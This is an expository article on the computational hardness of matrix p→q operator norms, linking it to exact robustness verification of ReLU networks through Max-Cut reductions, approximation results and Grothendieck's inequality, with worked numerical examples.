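# NP-hard operator norms and the exact verification of neural network robustness

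## What is an operator norm, and what does a robustness verifier compute?

An operator norm measures how far a matrix can stretch a vector. Robustness verification is the task of proving that a neural network keeps its answer when its input changes slightly. Interest in verification grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs almost identical to ordinary ones that radically change a network's output. Researchers proposed many defences and tested them by attacking them. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that several defences that looked successful at publication later fell to new attacks. A failed attack proves little, since a better one may exist. A verifier is a program that tries to prove robustness instead, by finding the largest value of a function over a small ball of inputs. Computing an operator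 norm also means maximizing a function over a ball, in this case the length of the matrix's output.

### Measuring vectors and matrices

A norm assigns a length to a vector, which is a list of numbers. For the vector (3, −4), the l_1 norm adds the absolute values and gives 7. The l_2 norm is the straight-line length, √(9 + 16) = 5, and the l_infinity norm is the largest absolute value, 4. For any p ≥ 1, the l_p norm raises each absolute value to the power p, adds the results, and takes the p-th root.

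The unit ball of a norm contains every vector of length at most 1. In the plane, the l_2 ball is a disc, the l_infinity ball is a square with corners (±1, ±1), and the l_1 ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes. For an image classifier, an l_infinity ball of radius ε around a picture contains every picture in which each pixel value differs from the original by at most ε.

Each norm also has a dual norm. The dual norm of a vector y is the largest value of the linear function y·x as x ranges over the original norm's unit ball. For y = (3, −4), the function is 3x_1 − 4x_2. On the square, the l_infinity ball, its maximum is 7, the l_1 norm of y, reached at (1, −1). On the diamond, the l_1 ball, its maximum is 4, the l_infinity norm of y, reached at (0, −1). On the disc, the l_2 ball, its maximum is 5, the l_2 norm of y, reached at (0.6, −0.8). In general, l_1 and l_infinity are dual to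 each other, and l_2 is its own dual.

An operator norm replaces the single linear function with a whole matrix of them. For a matrix A,

||A||_{p→q} = the maximum of ||Ax||_q over all x with ||x||_p ≤ 1.

The first index specifies the norm for inputs and the second the norm for outputs. Let A have the rows (1, −2) and (3, 4), so that Ax = (x_1 − 2x_2, 3x_1 + 4x_2), and measure inputs by l_infinity and outputs by l_1. The corner (1, 1) maps to (−1, 7), which has length 8, and the corner (1, −1) maps to (3, −1), which has length 4. The other two corners are the negatives of these and give the same lengths, so the norm is 8.

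Other norms give the same matrix different values. With l_infinity on both sides, the operator norm is 7, the largest row sum of absolute values. With l_1 on both sides, it is 6, the largest column sum of absolute values. With l_2 on both sides, it is about 5.12, the square root of the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA. Hendrickx and Olshevsky (2009) note in *Matrix p-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1, 2, ∞* that these three methods are fast for matrices of any size. The value 8 came from trying corners, and nobody has a fast method for that norm.

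### Networks, margins and the verification problem

A feedforward neural network computes in layers. In the definition that Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, uses, each node takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant called a bias, and applies an activation function to the result. In a ReLU network that function is max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. The smallest interesting case is the one-hidden-layer ReLU network,

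f(x) = W_2 max(0, W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,

where W_1 and W_2 are matrices of weights, b_1 and b_2 are vectors of biases, and the output layer is linear.

A classifier has one output, or score, per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin against a rival class is the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival, so the prediction is correct when every margin is positive. Given a network, an input x_0, a radius ε and a norm, the exact verification problem is to decide whether every margin is positive at every point within distance ε of x_0. In practice, verifiers often consider only valid inputs, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1, which reduces the region to check but does not change the nature of the task.

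That is a yes/no question. Two related problems are to find the worst-case margin, which is the smallest margin in the ball, and to find the smallest perturbation of any size that changes the prediction. For example, suppose a two-class classifier with no hidden layer has margin 2 + 3δ_1 − 4δ_2 after a perturbation (δ_1, δ_2). If each δ can range from −ε to ε, the dual norm of the coefficients is 3 + 4 = 7, so the worst-case margin is 2 − 7ε. At ε = 0.25 this is 0.25, and the answer to the yes/no question is yes. At ε = 0.3 it is −0.1, and the answer is no. The smallest perturbation that brings the margin down to zero has size 2/7, about 0.286.

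These quantities are harder to compute for a general network, but a program that answers the yes/no question can find the smallest perturbation and the worst-case margin by binary search. For the smallest perturbation, Tjeng and colleagues note that the program can test one radius, then a smaller one if the network fails or a larger one if it passes. If the critical radius lies between 0 and 1, ten answers locate it to within about a thousandth. The program can find the worst-case margin in the same way, by subtracting different constants t from the correct class's score, which only changes a bias, and checking whether the margin stays positive. A fast method for the yes/no question would therefore give a fast method for the other two problems, up to a chosen precision.

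### Maximising over a ball

Computing an operator norm and verifying robustness both involve maximising a function over a ball. The norm is the maximum of ||Ax||_q over a ball around the origin. Verification involves maximising, for each rival class, that class's score minus the correct class's score over a ball around x_0. The network is robust on that ball exactly when all these maxima are below zero.

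Such a maximum is hard to find mostly because the function being maximised is convex. A function is convex if the straight segment joining any two points of its graph never goes below the graph; x² is convex, and so is ||Ax||_q. Minimising a convex function over a ball is manageable because every local minimum is a global one, so a downhill search cannot get stuck at a higher one. (For ||Ax||_q the minimum is simply 0, at x = 0.) But a convex function can have local maxima that are not global. On the interval from −1 to 1, for example, x² + x/5 has local maxima of 0.8 at the left end and 1.2 at the right end, and an uphill search that starts at −0.5 stops at the lower one.

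The number of candidate peaks grows exponentially with the number of variables. A convex function on the l_infinity ball always reaches its maximum at a corner, and in n dimensions the ball has 2^n corners. For the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, which are 28 by 28 pixels, that is about 10^236 corners.

A problem can have many corners and still be easy. The linear function 3x_1 − 4x_2 reaches its maximum over the square at the corner where each coordinate takes the sign of its own coefficient. Maximising ||Ax||_1 is harder because different combinations of signs maximise the absolute values of different rows of Ax, so the best sign for one coordinate depends on the signs of the rest. Convex maximisation can still be easy over some sets, such as the l_1 ball, which has only 2n corners, so a program can try them all.

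The function that a verifier maximises need not be convex. In a network with one hidden layer, it is a weighted sum of ReLU units plus a constant. Units with positive weights contribute convex terms, units with negative weights contribute concave ones (convex functions turned upside down), and most networks have both. Two units are enough to build 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals 1 − |x|. On an interval centred at 0, this function peaks in the middle, so checking only the endpoints would miss the maximum.

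### NP, coNP and Max-Cut

Max-Cut is a convenient example of a problem that is hard in the precise sense used in complexity theory. Given a graph, which is a set of vertices with edges between some pairs, the task is to split the vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible are cut, meaning that they run from one group to the other. In a triangle, two of the three vertices must share a group, so the best split cuts two of the three edges. If each vertex i has a sign x_i, +1 for one group and −1 for the other, then an edge between i and j adds (1 − x_i x_j)/2 to the count, which is 1 if the edge is cut and 0 if not. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2026) formulates the problem this way, as a maximum over sign vectors, which are the corners of the unit l_infinity ball.

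The class P contains the yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps never exceeds a fixed power of the input's size. For an input of size 100, a cubic algorithm takes about a million steps, while one that tries all 2^100 possibilities takes about 10^30. The class NP contains the problems whose yes answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does this graph have a split that cuts at least k edges?" is in NP because the split itself is the proof, and a computer can check it by counting the cut edges. The class coNP contains the problems whose no answers have such proofs. "Does every split cut fewer than k edges?" is in coNP because a single split that cuts at least k edges proves that the answer is no. Nobody knows how to give short proofs of the yes answers in general.

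Robustness has the second form because it is a claim about every perturbation, which a single adversarial example refutes. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) therefore classifies robustness verification, the problem that verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN address, as coNP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in coNP. Other works, including *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), call it NP-complete. Both labels describe the same computation, but the problem is in NP if "yes" means that a counterexample exists and in coNP if "yes" means that none exists.

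Complexity theorists compare problems by reduction. A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a polynomial-time translation that turns every instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for Y would also solve X. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. Max-Cut is NP-hard, and Hendrickx and Olshevsky prove that certain operator norms are too by reducing Max-Cut to them, which means translating graphs into matrices. Translating matrices into graphs would not, alone, show that the norms are hard. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, gives more familiar examples, such as finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, or the shortest tour through a list of cities. Tens of thousands of such problems reduce to each other, so either all of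 them have fast algorithms or none does.

Whether P = NP, known as the P versus NP question, is still open as of December 2026. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns the size of the circuits (formulas that can reuse intermediate results) that compute certain polynomials. These proofs do not settle the original question, and people who follow it closely disagree about how near an answer is. The blog post advises readers not to expect one from AI soon, while the theorist Scott Aaronson, whom Basu and Sabin quote, feels that a proof of P ≠ NP is "not far". Until the question is settled, every hardness result here carries the condition "unless P = NP".

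Hardness results also concern the worst instance. NP-hardness rules out, under that condition, a polynomial-time algorithm that is right on every input, but many inputs may be easy. For example, if a graph has no cycle of odd length, a simple colouring procedure finds a split that cuts every edge. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026), Soltanalian tested whether hard networks are contrived cases that any small disturbance would make easy, by adding random noise to every weight and bias of a network before verification. According to Wurm's summary, no verifier that is always right can then run in polynomial time on average over the noise, unless all NP problems have fast randomised algorithms. This result does not directly apply to the networks that training produces.

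When the exact answer is too hard to compute, an approximation may be enough. An algorithm for Max-Cut has approximation factor α if it always cuts at least α times as many edges as the best split. The algorithm that Michel Goemans and David Williamson introduced in the 1990s achieves about 0.878, so on a graph whose best split cuts 1,000 edges it guarantees about 878. For a long time nobody knew whether a fast algorithm could do better. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (July 2026) still gives 16/17, about 0.941, as the threshold above which approximation is known to be NP-hard without further assumptions. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a catalogue of results from an OpenAI model, has since closed the gap with a proof that every fixed factor above the Goemans–Williamson constant is NP-hard to achieve.

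### Exact and incomplete verifiers

The two kinds of verifier also differ in whether they approximate. An exact, or complete, verifier works with the precise set of outputs that the network can produce from the ball and, given enough time, returns either a proof of robustness or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier works with a larger, simpler set that contains the true one, so it never certifies a false property but may fail to certify a true one. In the linear example above, at ε = 0.25, the margin starts at 2 and can fall by at most 1.75. A bound that overestimates the fall by 10 percent gives 1.925 and still certifies the input. One that overestimates it by 20 percent gives 2.1 and leaves the case open, although the classifier is robust. Tjeng and colleagues add that an exact verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, except that more time lets it settle more cases.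 For one MNIST classifier, with pixel changes of up to 0.1, they settled every test image, finding adversarial examples for 4.38 percent and proving the rest robust. In the annual competition for verifiers, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

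### The open question

A proof that exact verification inherits the hardness of operator norms has to translate matrices into networks, and choose the input, the radius and the biases so that the size of the norm determines whether the margin stays positive. The resemblance between the two maximisations is not enough, since a linear classifier's worst-case margin is also a maximum over a ball and takes one line of arithmetic to compute. Even with such a translation, the two problems could differ in difficulty. Verification might be harder because a ReLU network can compute functions, like 1 − |x|, that are not the norm of anything, or it might be easier when the architecture is restricted or the number of inputs is small. If verification is as hard in the worst case as computing the norms, it also matters in practice how much a verifier with limited time can still guarantee.

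## Which operator norms are hard to compute, and why?

Computing an operator norm exactly is NP-hard for most choices of input norm ℓp and output norm ℓq. The known exceptions for general matrices are p = 1 with any q, q = ∞ with any p, and p = q = 2, each of which has a simple formula. Steinberg (2005), in *Computation of Matrix Norms with Applications to Robust Optimization*, conjectured that every other pair is hard and proved it for all pairs with p > q. Later proofs covered the remaining pairs with p = q and some of those with p < q.

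### Three formulas

If p = 1, the norm is the largest l_q length of any column of A. The l_1 ball is a diamond whose corners have a single entry of 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere. The l_q length of Ax is a convex function of x, so it reaches its maximum over the diamond at a corner, and A maps each corner to one of its columns, up to sign. The earlier matrix with rows (1, −2) and (3, 4) has columns (1, 3) and (−2, 4), whose l_2 lengths are √10 and √20, so its 1→2 norm is √20, about 4.47.

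If q = ∞, the norm is the largest l_{p*} norm of any row of A, where l_{p*} is the dual of l_p and 1/p + 1/p* = 1. This is because the l_infinity length of Ax is the largest absolute value among its entries. Each entry is a linear function of x, and the maximum of a linear function over the l_p unit ball is the dual norm of its coefficients. In the example, the rows have l_2 lengths √5 and 5, so the 2→∞ norm is 5, reached at x = (0.6, 0.8).

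If p = q = 2, the norm is the largest singular value of A, which is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA. The squared length of Ax is a quadratic function of x. The eigenvectors of AᵀA are perpendicular, so a rotation can line them up with the coordinate axes, and it leaves the l_2 ball unchanged. For the example matrix, the function becomes roughly 26.18y_1² + 3.82y_2² in the rotated coordinates. Since y_1² + y_2² is at most 1, the maximum is 26.18, whose square root is the 5.12 given earlier. Rotation generally changes the other l_p balls, so this method does not extend to them.

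### Duality

Every operator norm equals another operator norm of the transposed matrix:

||A||_{p→q} = ||Aᵀ||_{q*→p*}.

To see why, write the l_q length of Ax as the largest value of y·Ax over all y with ||y||_{q*} ≤ 1. The operator norm is then the maximum of y·Ax over x and y together. Since y·Ax equals x·Aᵀy, maximising over x first gives the l_{p*} length of Aᵀy, and then maximising over y gives the norm on the right.

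The formula for q = ∞ is therefore the formula for p = 1 applied to the transpose of A. Similarly, the 4→4 norm is exactly as hard to compute as the 4/3→4/3 norm, and the ∞→2 norm is exactly as hard as the 2→1 norm. However, as Objois and Vladu (2025) point out in *Approximating q → p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time*, duality never turns a case with p > q into one with p < q. The case p < q therefore needs its own proofs.

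The ∞→1 norm is its own dual. Both x and y range over cubes, so computing the norm means choosing a sign for every row and every column of A to maximize the signed sum of its entries. The best row signs are obvious once the column signs are fixed, and vice versa, but choosing both together is hard.

### A proof from Max-Cut

Jiří Rohn proved in 2000 that the ∞→1 norm is NP-hard to compute. Hendrickx and Olshevsky later gave a short proof for every ∞→q norm with finite q.

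The construction starts with a graph G and gives each edge an arbitrary direction. The edge-vertex incidence matrix M(G) has one row per edge and one column per vertex. The row for an edge from i to j has 1 in column i, −1 in column j and 0 elsewhere, so the corresponding entry of M(G)x is x_i − x_j.

Because ||M(G)x||_q is a convex function of x, it attains its maximum over the cube at a corner. If one coordinate of a point in the cube varies between −1 and 1 while the others stay fixed, the norm is a convex function of that coordinate, so its value at one of the two endpoints is at least as large as at the original point. Moving each coordinate in turn to such an endpoint leads to a corner without lowering the value.

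Each corner is a sign vector and so describes a split of the vertices. The entry x_i − x_j is 0 if i and j are in the same group and ±2 if the split cuts the edge between them. The q-th power of the length is therefore 2^q times the number of cut edges, and the best corner gives

||M(G)||_{∞→q} = 2 · maxcut(G)^{1/q},

where maxcut(G) is the largest number of edges that any split cuts.

For a triangle with edges directed from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1, the matrix M has the rows

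(1, −1, 0)
(0, 1, −1)
(−1, 0, 1).

The cube has eight corners. Opposite corners give the same length, so four are enough to check.

| Corner x | Mx | l_1 length | Edges cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, −1) | (0, 2, −2) | 4 | 2 |
| (1, −1, 1) | (2, −2, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | (−2, 0, 2) | 4 | 2 |

The largest cut has 2 edges and the ∞→1 norm is 4, as the formula predicts. The ∞→2 norm of the same matrix is 2√2, about 2.83.

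A polynomial-time algorithm for the ∞→1 norm would therefore solve Max-Cut in polynomial time, because the maximum cut is half the norm of M(G), and M(G) is quick to write down, with one row per edge. Its entries are all −1, 0 or 1, so the ∞→1 norm is NP-hard to compute even for matrices this simple. The same reduction gives no information for q = ∞, where the norm is easy to compute, because the ∞→∞ norm of M(G) is 2 for every graph that has an edge.

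Steinberg describes a related reduction showing that the ∞→1 norm remains hard to compute for symmetric matrices. Let L = MᵀM. This matrix is symmetric and positive semidefinite, meaning that x·Lx is never negative, which makes many optimisation problems easier. For such a matrix the best row signs and the best column signs can be the same, so the ∞→1 norm of L is the maximum of x·Lx over the cube. Since x·Lx is the squared l_2 length of Mx, at a corner of the cube it equals 4 times the number of cut edges, and the norm is therefore 4 times the largest cut. For the triangle, L has 2 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, it maps (1, 1, −1) to (2, 2, −4), and its norm is 8. The ∞→1 norm of L is also the square of the ∞→2 norm of M, so the ∞→2 norm is hard to compute as well, and by duality so is the 2→1 norm.

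### Hardness without corners

For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the l_p ball is smooth, and the maximum could lie anywhere on its surface. The hardness proofs here start from a matrix whose maximisers are exactly the sign vectors, scaled to fit the ball. They then add a term that distinguishes between the sign vectors and encodes an NP-hard problem.

If p > q, the hardness proof can start from the identity matrix. Among vectors of a given l_p length, those whose entries all have the same absolute value have the largest l_q length. For example, (1, 1) and (√2, 0) have the same l_2 length, but their l_1 lengths are 2 and about 1.41. Steinberg combined this fact with number partitioning, an NP-hard problem that asks whether a list of positive integers a_1, …, a_n splits into two groups with equal sums. Such a split exists exactly when some vector x with entries ±1 satisfies a·x = 0.

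Steinberg's matrix is I − δaaᵀ, where I is the identity, aaᵀ has entries a_i a_j, and δ is a small positive number. It maps x to x − δ(a·x)a. If a sign vector x satisfies a·x = 0, the matrix leaves it unchanged, so it keeps the largest possible length. If none does, the matrix shortens every sign vector slightly.

In the ∞→1 case, if δ is small enough, a sign vector x maps to a vector of l_1 length n − δ(a·x)², so the norm depends only on the most even split of the weights. With δ = 0.01 and the weights 1, 2 and 3, the norm is exactly 3, because 1 + 2 = 3. With the weights 1, 2 and 4, the most even split leaves a difference of 1, and the norm is 2.99. For the other pairs with p > q, Steinberg proved a lower bound on the gap between the norms with and without an even split, and showed that a suitable δ can be found in polynomial time. Number partitioning is hard only when the weights have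 many digits, so this proof needs matrices with very precise entries.

If p = q, the identity is no use, since it leaves every l_p length as it was. Hendrickx and Olshevsky replaced it with a matrix of 2n rows, here called T. Arrange the n coordinates in a circle. For each pair of neighbours, T has one row that adds them and one that subtracts them. For p > 2, any two numbers u and v satisfy

|u + v|^p + |u − v|^p ≤ 2^{p−1}(|u|^p + |v|^p),

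with equality only if |u| = |v|. Adding up these inequalities around the circle shows that ||Tx||_p is at most 2||x||_p, with equality only if all the coordinates have the same absolute value. The maximisers of T are therefore the 2^n sign vectors and their multiples.

The inequality also shows why the hardness argument does not apply at p = 2. The pairs (1, 1) and (2^{1/4}, 0) have the same l_4 length, but at p = 4 the left side is 16 for the first and 4 for the second. At p = 2 the inequality becomes an equality for all u and v, and T doubles the length of every vector, so it no longer stretches sign vectors more than others.

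Hendrickx and Olshevsky then multiply T by a large weight, 64pn⁸/(p − 2), and stack it on top of M(G). For the triangle and p = 4, the weight is 839,808. This weight forces every coordinate of the maximiser, suitably scaled, to be within 1/(4^p n⁶) of 1 or −1. T contributes the same amount at every sign vector, so any difference between sign vectors comes from M(G). The p-th power of the norm, multiplied by n, is then a known constant plus 2^p · maxcut(G), up to a tiny error. Because the size of a cut is a whole number, rounding removes the error, so computing the norm would give the size of the largest cut.

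Repeating T many times has the same effect as the large weight, so the result holds even for matrices with entries −1, 0 and 1. Duality then extends it from p > 2 to p between 1 and 2, which completes the proof. The theorem rules out only very accurate computation, to within a relative error of about 1/n^{8p+11}, which for p = 4 is 1/n⁴³. The next section discusses whether rougher estimates are possible.

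### The map of pairs

These results settle every pair with p ≥ q. The pairs with p < q, called hypercontractive, were still open when Hendrickx and Olshevsky wrote in 2009, and the methods above do not readily extend to them. When p < q, vectors with a single nonzero entry have the largest l_q length for a given l_p length. A matrix built to encode a graph may then reach its norm at a vector concentrated on a few vertices, which does not show how best to split the rest. *Inapproximability of Matrix p → q Norms* (Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes this obstacle and a way around it when p and q lie on the same side of 2.

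The p→2 norm is hard to compute when p > 2, and Bhattiprolu and colleagues use this to show that the p→q norm is hard when 2 < p < q. They take a matrix A whose p→2 norm is hard to compute and multiply it by a tall random matrix B, chosen so that the l_q length of By is close to a fixed multiple of the l_2 length of y for every vector y. The p→q norm of BA is then close to the same multiple of the p→2 norm of A, so an algorithm for the p→q norm would also solve the p→2 problem. By duality, the p→q norm is also hard when 1 < p < q < 2. Because B is random, the proof shows only that a fast algorithm for these norms would give fast randomised algorithms for all of NP, which is slightly weaker than the usual conclusion.

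The method fails if p ≤ 2 ≤ q. At p = 2 it would have to start from the 2→2 norm, which is easy to compute, and for smaller p it would have to start from another hypercontractive norm. *Estimating the Matrix p → q Norm* (Guth, Maldague and Urschel, 2023) reports that Boaz Barak and colleagues used a different proof in 2012 to show that one norm in this region, the 2→4 norm, is NP-hard to compute to high precision. The 2→4 norm also comes up in quantum information theory, in the problem of distinguishing entangled states from separable ones.

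| Input and output norms | Exact computation for general matrices | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1, or q = ∞, or p = q = 2 | polynomial time | the formulas above |
| p = ∞, q = 1 | NP-hard | Rohn, 2000 |
| p > q | NP-hard | Steinberg, 2005 |
| p = q, except 1, 2 and ∞ | NP-hard | Hendrickx and Olshevsky, 2009 |
| p = 2, q = 4 | NP-hard | Barak and colleagues, 2012 |
| 2 < p < q < ∞, or 1 < p < q < 2 | NP-hard under randomised reductions | Bhattiprolu and colleagues, 2018 |
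| other pairs with 1 < p ≤ 2 ≤ q < ∞ | no fast algorithm known | no hardness proof in the survey by Guth and colleagues |

The list of easy pairs has not grown since Steinberg's thesis. In *A Fast and Accurate Algorithm for the p → q Norm*, Pirazzini and Spielman (2026) still name only the classical cases for general matrices.

### What makes a pair hard

Most of these proofs rely on a choice among exponentially many sign vectors. The choice can come from the input ball when it is a cube, which has 2^n corners. It can also come from the output norm, because the l_1 norm of a vector z is the largest value of y·z over all sign vectors y. For the 2→1 norm, the input ball is smooth, so the choice comes from the output, where there are 2^m sign vectors for a matrix with m rows.

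The ∞→∞ and 1→1 norms are easy to compute because one side of each problem, the output or the input, has only a short list of candidates to check. For the ∞→∞ norm, the input ball is the whole cube, but the l_infinity length of the output is the largest of m absolute values, so an algorithm can treat the rows separately and choose the best signs for each. For the 1→1 norm, the output length is a sum of absolute values, but the input ball has only 2n corners to try.

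When neither side does, the only known efficient way to compute the norm for general matrices is the rotation argument for p = q = 2, which fails if a cube replaces one of the balls. In the triangle example, the smallest l_2 ball that contains the cube has radius √3. The singular-value formula shows that the largest squared l_2 length of Mx over that ball is 9. One maximiser is (√1.5, −√1.5, 0), which lies outside the cube because √1.5 ≈ 1.22 is greater than 1. The maximum within the cube is 8, so the formula gives only an upper bound, and finding the exact value means going back to the corners.

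The easy cases also depend on the exact shape of the ball. *The Generalized Matrix Norm Problem* (Kulmburg, 2025) studies balls of the form ||Bx||_p ≤ 1, where B is a second matrix. With p = 1, such a ball can have far more than 2n corners, so the column formula no longer applies. The duality between A and its transpose also fails.

### Non-negative matrices

If no entry of the matrix A is negative, computing the norm does not require a search over the signs of x's coordinates. Replacing every coordinate of x by its absolute value leaves ||x||_p unchanged and cannot make any entry of Ax smaller in absolute value, so some maximiser has no negative coordinates. For l_infinity inputs, the vector of all ones is a maximiser. If every −1 in the triangle's matrix became a 1, its ∞→1 norm would be 6, the sum of all the entries.

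The exception also covers any matrix that can be made non-negative by changing the signs of whole rows and columns, since these changes do not affect the norm. An incidence matrix M(G) can be made non-negative in this way exactly when the two ends of every edge can be given opposite signs, which means that some split of the vertices cuts every edge. This is possible only for graphs without odd cycles, for which Max-Cut is easy anyway. The smallest graph with an odd cycle is the triangle.

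Without the signs, the problem is still to maximise a convex function over a curved surface. Steinberg found that for p ≥ q the substitution u_i = x_i^p removes this difficulty too. The non-negative vectors x of l_p length 1 then correspond to the non-negative vectors u whose entries add up to 1, which form a flat set. As a function of u, ||Ax||_q is concave, so every local maximum is global and an uphill search can find the maximum.

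The 2×2 identity matrix illustrates this. With p = 2 and q = 1, the function is √u + √(1 − u), which has a single peak at u = 1/2. With p = 2 and q = 4, where p < q, it is the fourth root of u² + (1 − u)². That function is lowest at u = 1/2 and peaks at both ends, so the change of variables does not help.

Research on non-negative matrices with p ≥ q has since focused on faster algorithms. In 1974 David Boyd proposed an iterative method similar to the one that finds the largest singular value, but he did not bound its running time. Aditya Bhaskara and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan later proved that it runs in polynomial time, though the polynomial was large. Objois and Vladu's algorithm is the first to run in nearly linear time. Up to logarithmic factors, its running time is proportional to s/(pε), where s is the number of nonzero entries and ε is the relative error.

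Their algorithm starts from a guess V for the norm. At each step it computes a score for every coordinate of x, which measures how much the output would grow, relative to the input, if that coordinate increased. It then increases every coordinate whose score exceeds a threshold set by V. Eventually it either finds a vector that A stretches by at least (1 − ε)V or finds that no score is high enough, which proves that the guess was too large. Repeating this with different guesses locates the norm. The method requires a non-negative matrix, because otherwise increasing a coordinate could shrink the output.

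An algorithm whose running time is proportional to 1/ε is slow when ε is very small. The algorithm of Pirazzini and Spielman takes time proportional to s^{3/2} log(1/ε), again ignoring logarithmic factors, and is faster when ε is below about 1/√s, which is a relative error of a thousandth for a matrix with a million nonzero entries. At each step it solves a system of linear equations using fast solvers designed for equations that describe graphs, an idea that Pirazzini and Spielman credit to ChatGPT-6 Pro. In their tests, the algorithm ran up to about 20 times faster than the commercial solver MOSEK.

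For p < q, Objois and Vladu note, no polynomial-time algorithm is known even for non-negative matrices. Signs are no longer a problem, but an algorithm still has to find the coordinates on which x should concentrate. Suppose a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix has ones scattered over 5 percent of its entries and zeros elsewhere, except for a 100 × 100 block of ones. With p = 4/3 and q = 4, the matrix stretches a vector spread evenly over all columns by a factor of about 5, and one spread evenly over the block's columns by about 10. With p = q = 2, the factors are about 500 and 112, so the block hardly matters. Computing the norm for p < q can therefore involve finding a dense block hidden in a large matrix. *Approximating Matrix p-norms* (Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan, 2010) suggests that proving these norms hard may be tied to proving the hardness of the densest-subgraph problem, which asks for the group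 of k vertices with the most edges among them.

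## How closely can the hard norms be approximated?

A polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the ∞→1 norm of any matrix to within a factor of 1.78. A proof that OpenAI released in October 2026 implies that no such algorithm can do noticeably better unless P = NP. Most other hard norms are harder to approximate. Unless p ≥ 2 ≥ q, nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm that approximates a hard p→q norm to within a constant factor, and for many pairs of p and q there is strong evidence that none exists.

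### Replacing signs with unit vectors

The ∞→1 norm is a maximum over two sign vectors:

||A||_{∞→1} = max yᵀAx = max Σ A_ij y_i x_j, with every y_i and x_j equal to 1 or −1.

The semidefinite relaxation replaces each sign with a unit vector and each product of signs with an inner product:

SDP(A) = max Σ A_ij (u_i·v_j), with every u_i and v_j a vector of l_2 length 1.

For an m × n matrix, vectors with m + n coordinates are enough. SDP(A) is never smaller than the norm, because the signs 1 and −1 are one-dimensional unit vectors.

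The relaxed problem is easier because its objective depends only on the inner products of the vectors. These form a positive semidefinite matrix with ones on its diagonal, and every such matrix comes from some set of unit vectors. The average of two such matrices is another one, and the objective is linear in the entries, so every local maximum is a global maximum. An algorithm can find the maximum to any chosen precision in polynomial time. Signs can't be averaged in the same way, since the average of 1 and −1 is 0, which is not a sign.

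In the triangle's matrix, the row for an edge from i to j contributes u·(v_i − v_j). This is largest when u points along v_i − v_j, and it then equals the distance between v_i and v_j. The relaxation therefore places three points on a unit sphere to maximize the sum of the distances between them. Signs allow only the points 1 and −1, so at least two of the three points coincide and the total is at most 0 + 2 + 2 = 4. Three points spaced 120° apart on a circle are √3 from each other, for a total of 3√3, about 5.20. No arrangement does better, because the squares of the three distances add up to 9 − ||v_1 + v_2 + v_3||², which is at most 9. The relaxation thus overestimates the norm by a factor of 1.30.

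The ratio is larger for a smaller matrix A with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose ∞→1 norm is 2. In the relaxation, v_1 and v_2 can be perpendicular, so v_1 + v_2 and v_1 − v_2 both have length √2. The relaxation's value is therefore 2√2, and the ratio is about 1.41.

Alexander Grothendieck proved in the 1950s that this ratio cannot grow without limit, however large the matrix. Grothendieck's inequality is

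SDP(A) ≤ K_G · ||A||_{∞→1} for every real matrix A,

where the Grothendieck constant K_G is the smallest number that makes it true. Since K_G is below 1.78, a relaxation value of 100 guarantees that the norm lies between 56 and 100.

### From vectors back to signs

One way to bound K_G from above is to turn the unit vectors back into signs without losing too much of the objective value. The simplest method cuts space with a random hyperplane through the origin and gives each vector the sign 1 or −1 according to which side it lies on. The hyperplane separates two vectors at an angle θ with probability θ/π. If their inner product is t, the expected product of their signs is 1 − 2θ/π, which equals (2/π) arcsin t.

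This gives the true norm, 4, on the triangle. Each edge's vector u is at 30° to v_i and 150° to v_j, so the expected products are 2/3 and −2/3. Each of the three edges therefore contributes 4/3, for a total of 4.

The cut can lose much more of the relaxed value for other matrices, because it shrinks small inner products proportionally more than large ones. An inner product near 0 is multiplied by about 0.64, while an inner product of 1 stays at 1. If terms with inner products near 0 add 10 to the relaxed value and terms with inner products near 1 subtract 5, the relaxed value is 5, but the expected value after the cut is only about 6.4 − 5 = 1.4.

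Jean-Louis Krivine found a remedy in 1977. Before cutting, replace the vectors with new unit vectors whose inner products are sin(ct) instead of t, where c = ln(1 + √2) ≈ 0.881. The expected product of signs is then

(2/π) arcsin(sin(ct)) = (2c/π)t ≈ 0.561t.

Every term now shrinks by the same factor, so the total does too. Some choice of signs gives at least the average value, so the norm is at least 0.561 times SDP(A). This gives K_G ≤ π/(2 ln(1 + √2)) ≈ 1.782.

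The new vectors come from the series sin(ct) = ct − (ct)³/6 + (ct)⁵/120 − …. The list of all products of k coordinates of u and the matching list for v have inner product t^k. Joining suitable multiples of these lists for k = 1, 3, 5 and so on, with minus signs in some of v's lists, gives two new vectors whose inner product is sin(ct). The squared length of each new vector is the same series at t = 1 without the minus signs, c + c³/6 + c⁵/120 + …, which equals 1 exactly when c = ln(1 + √2).

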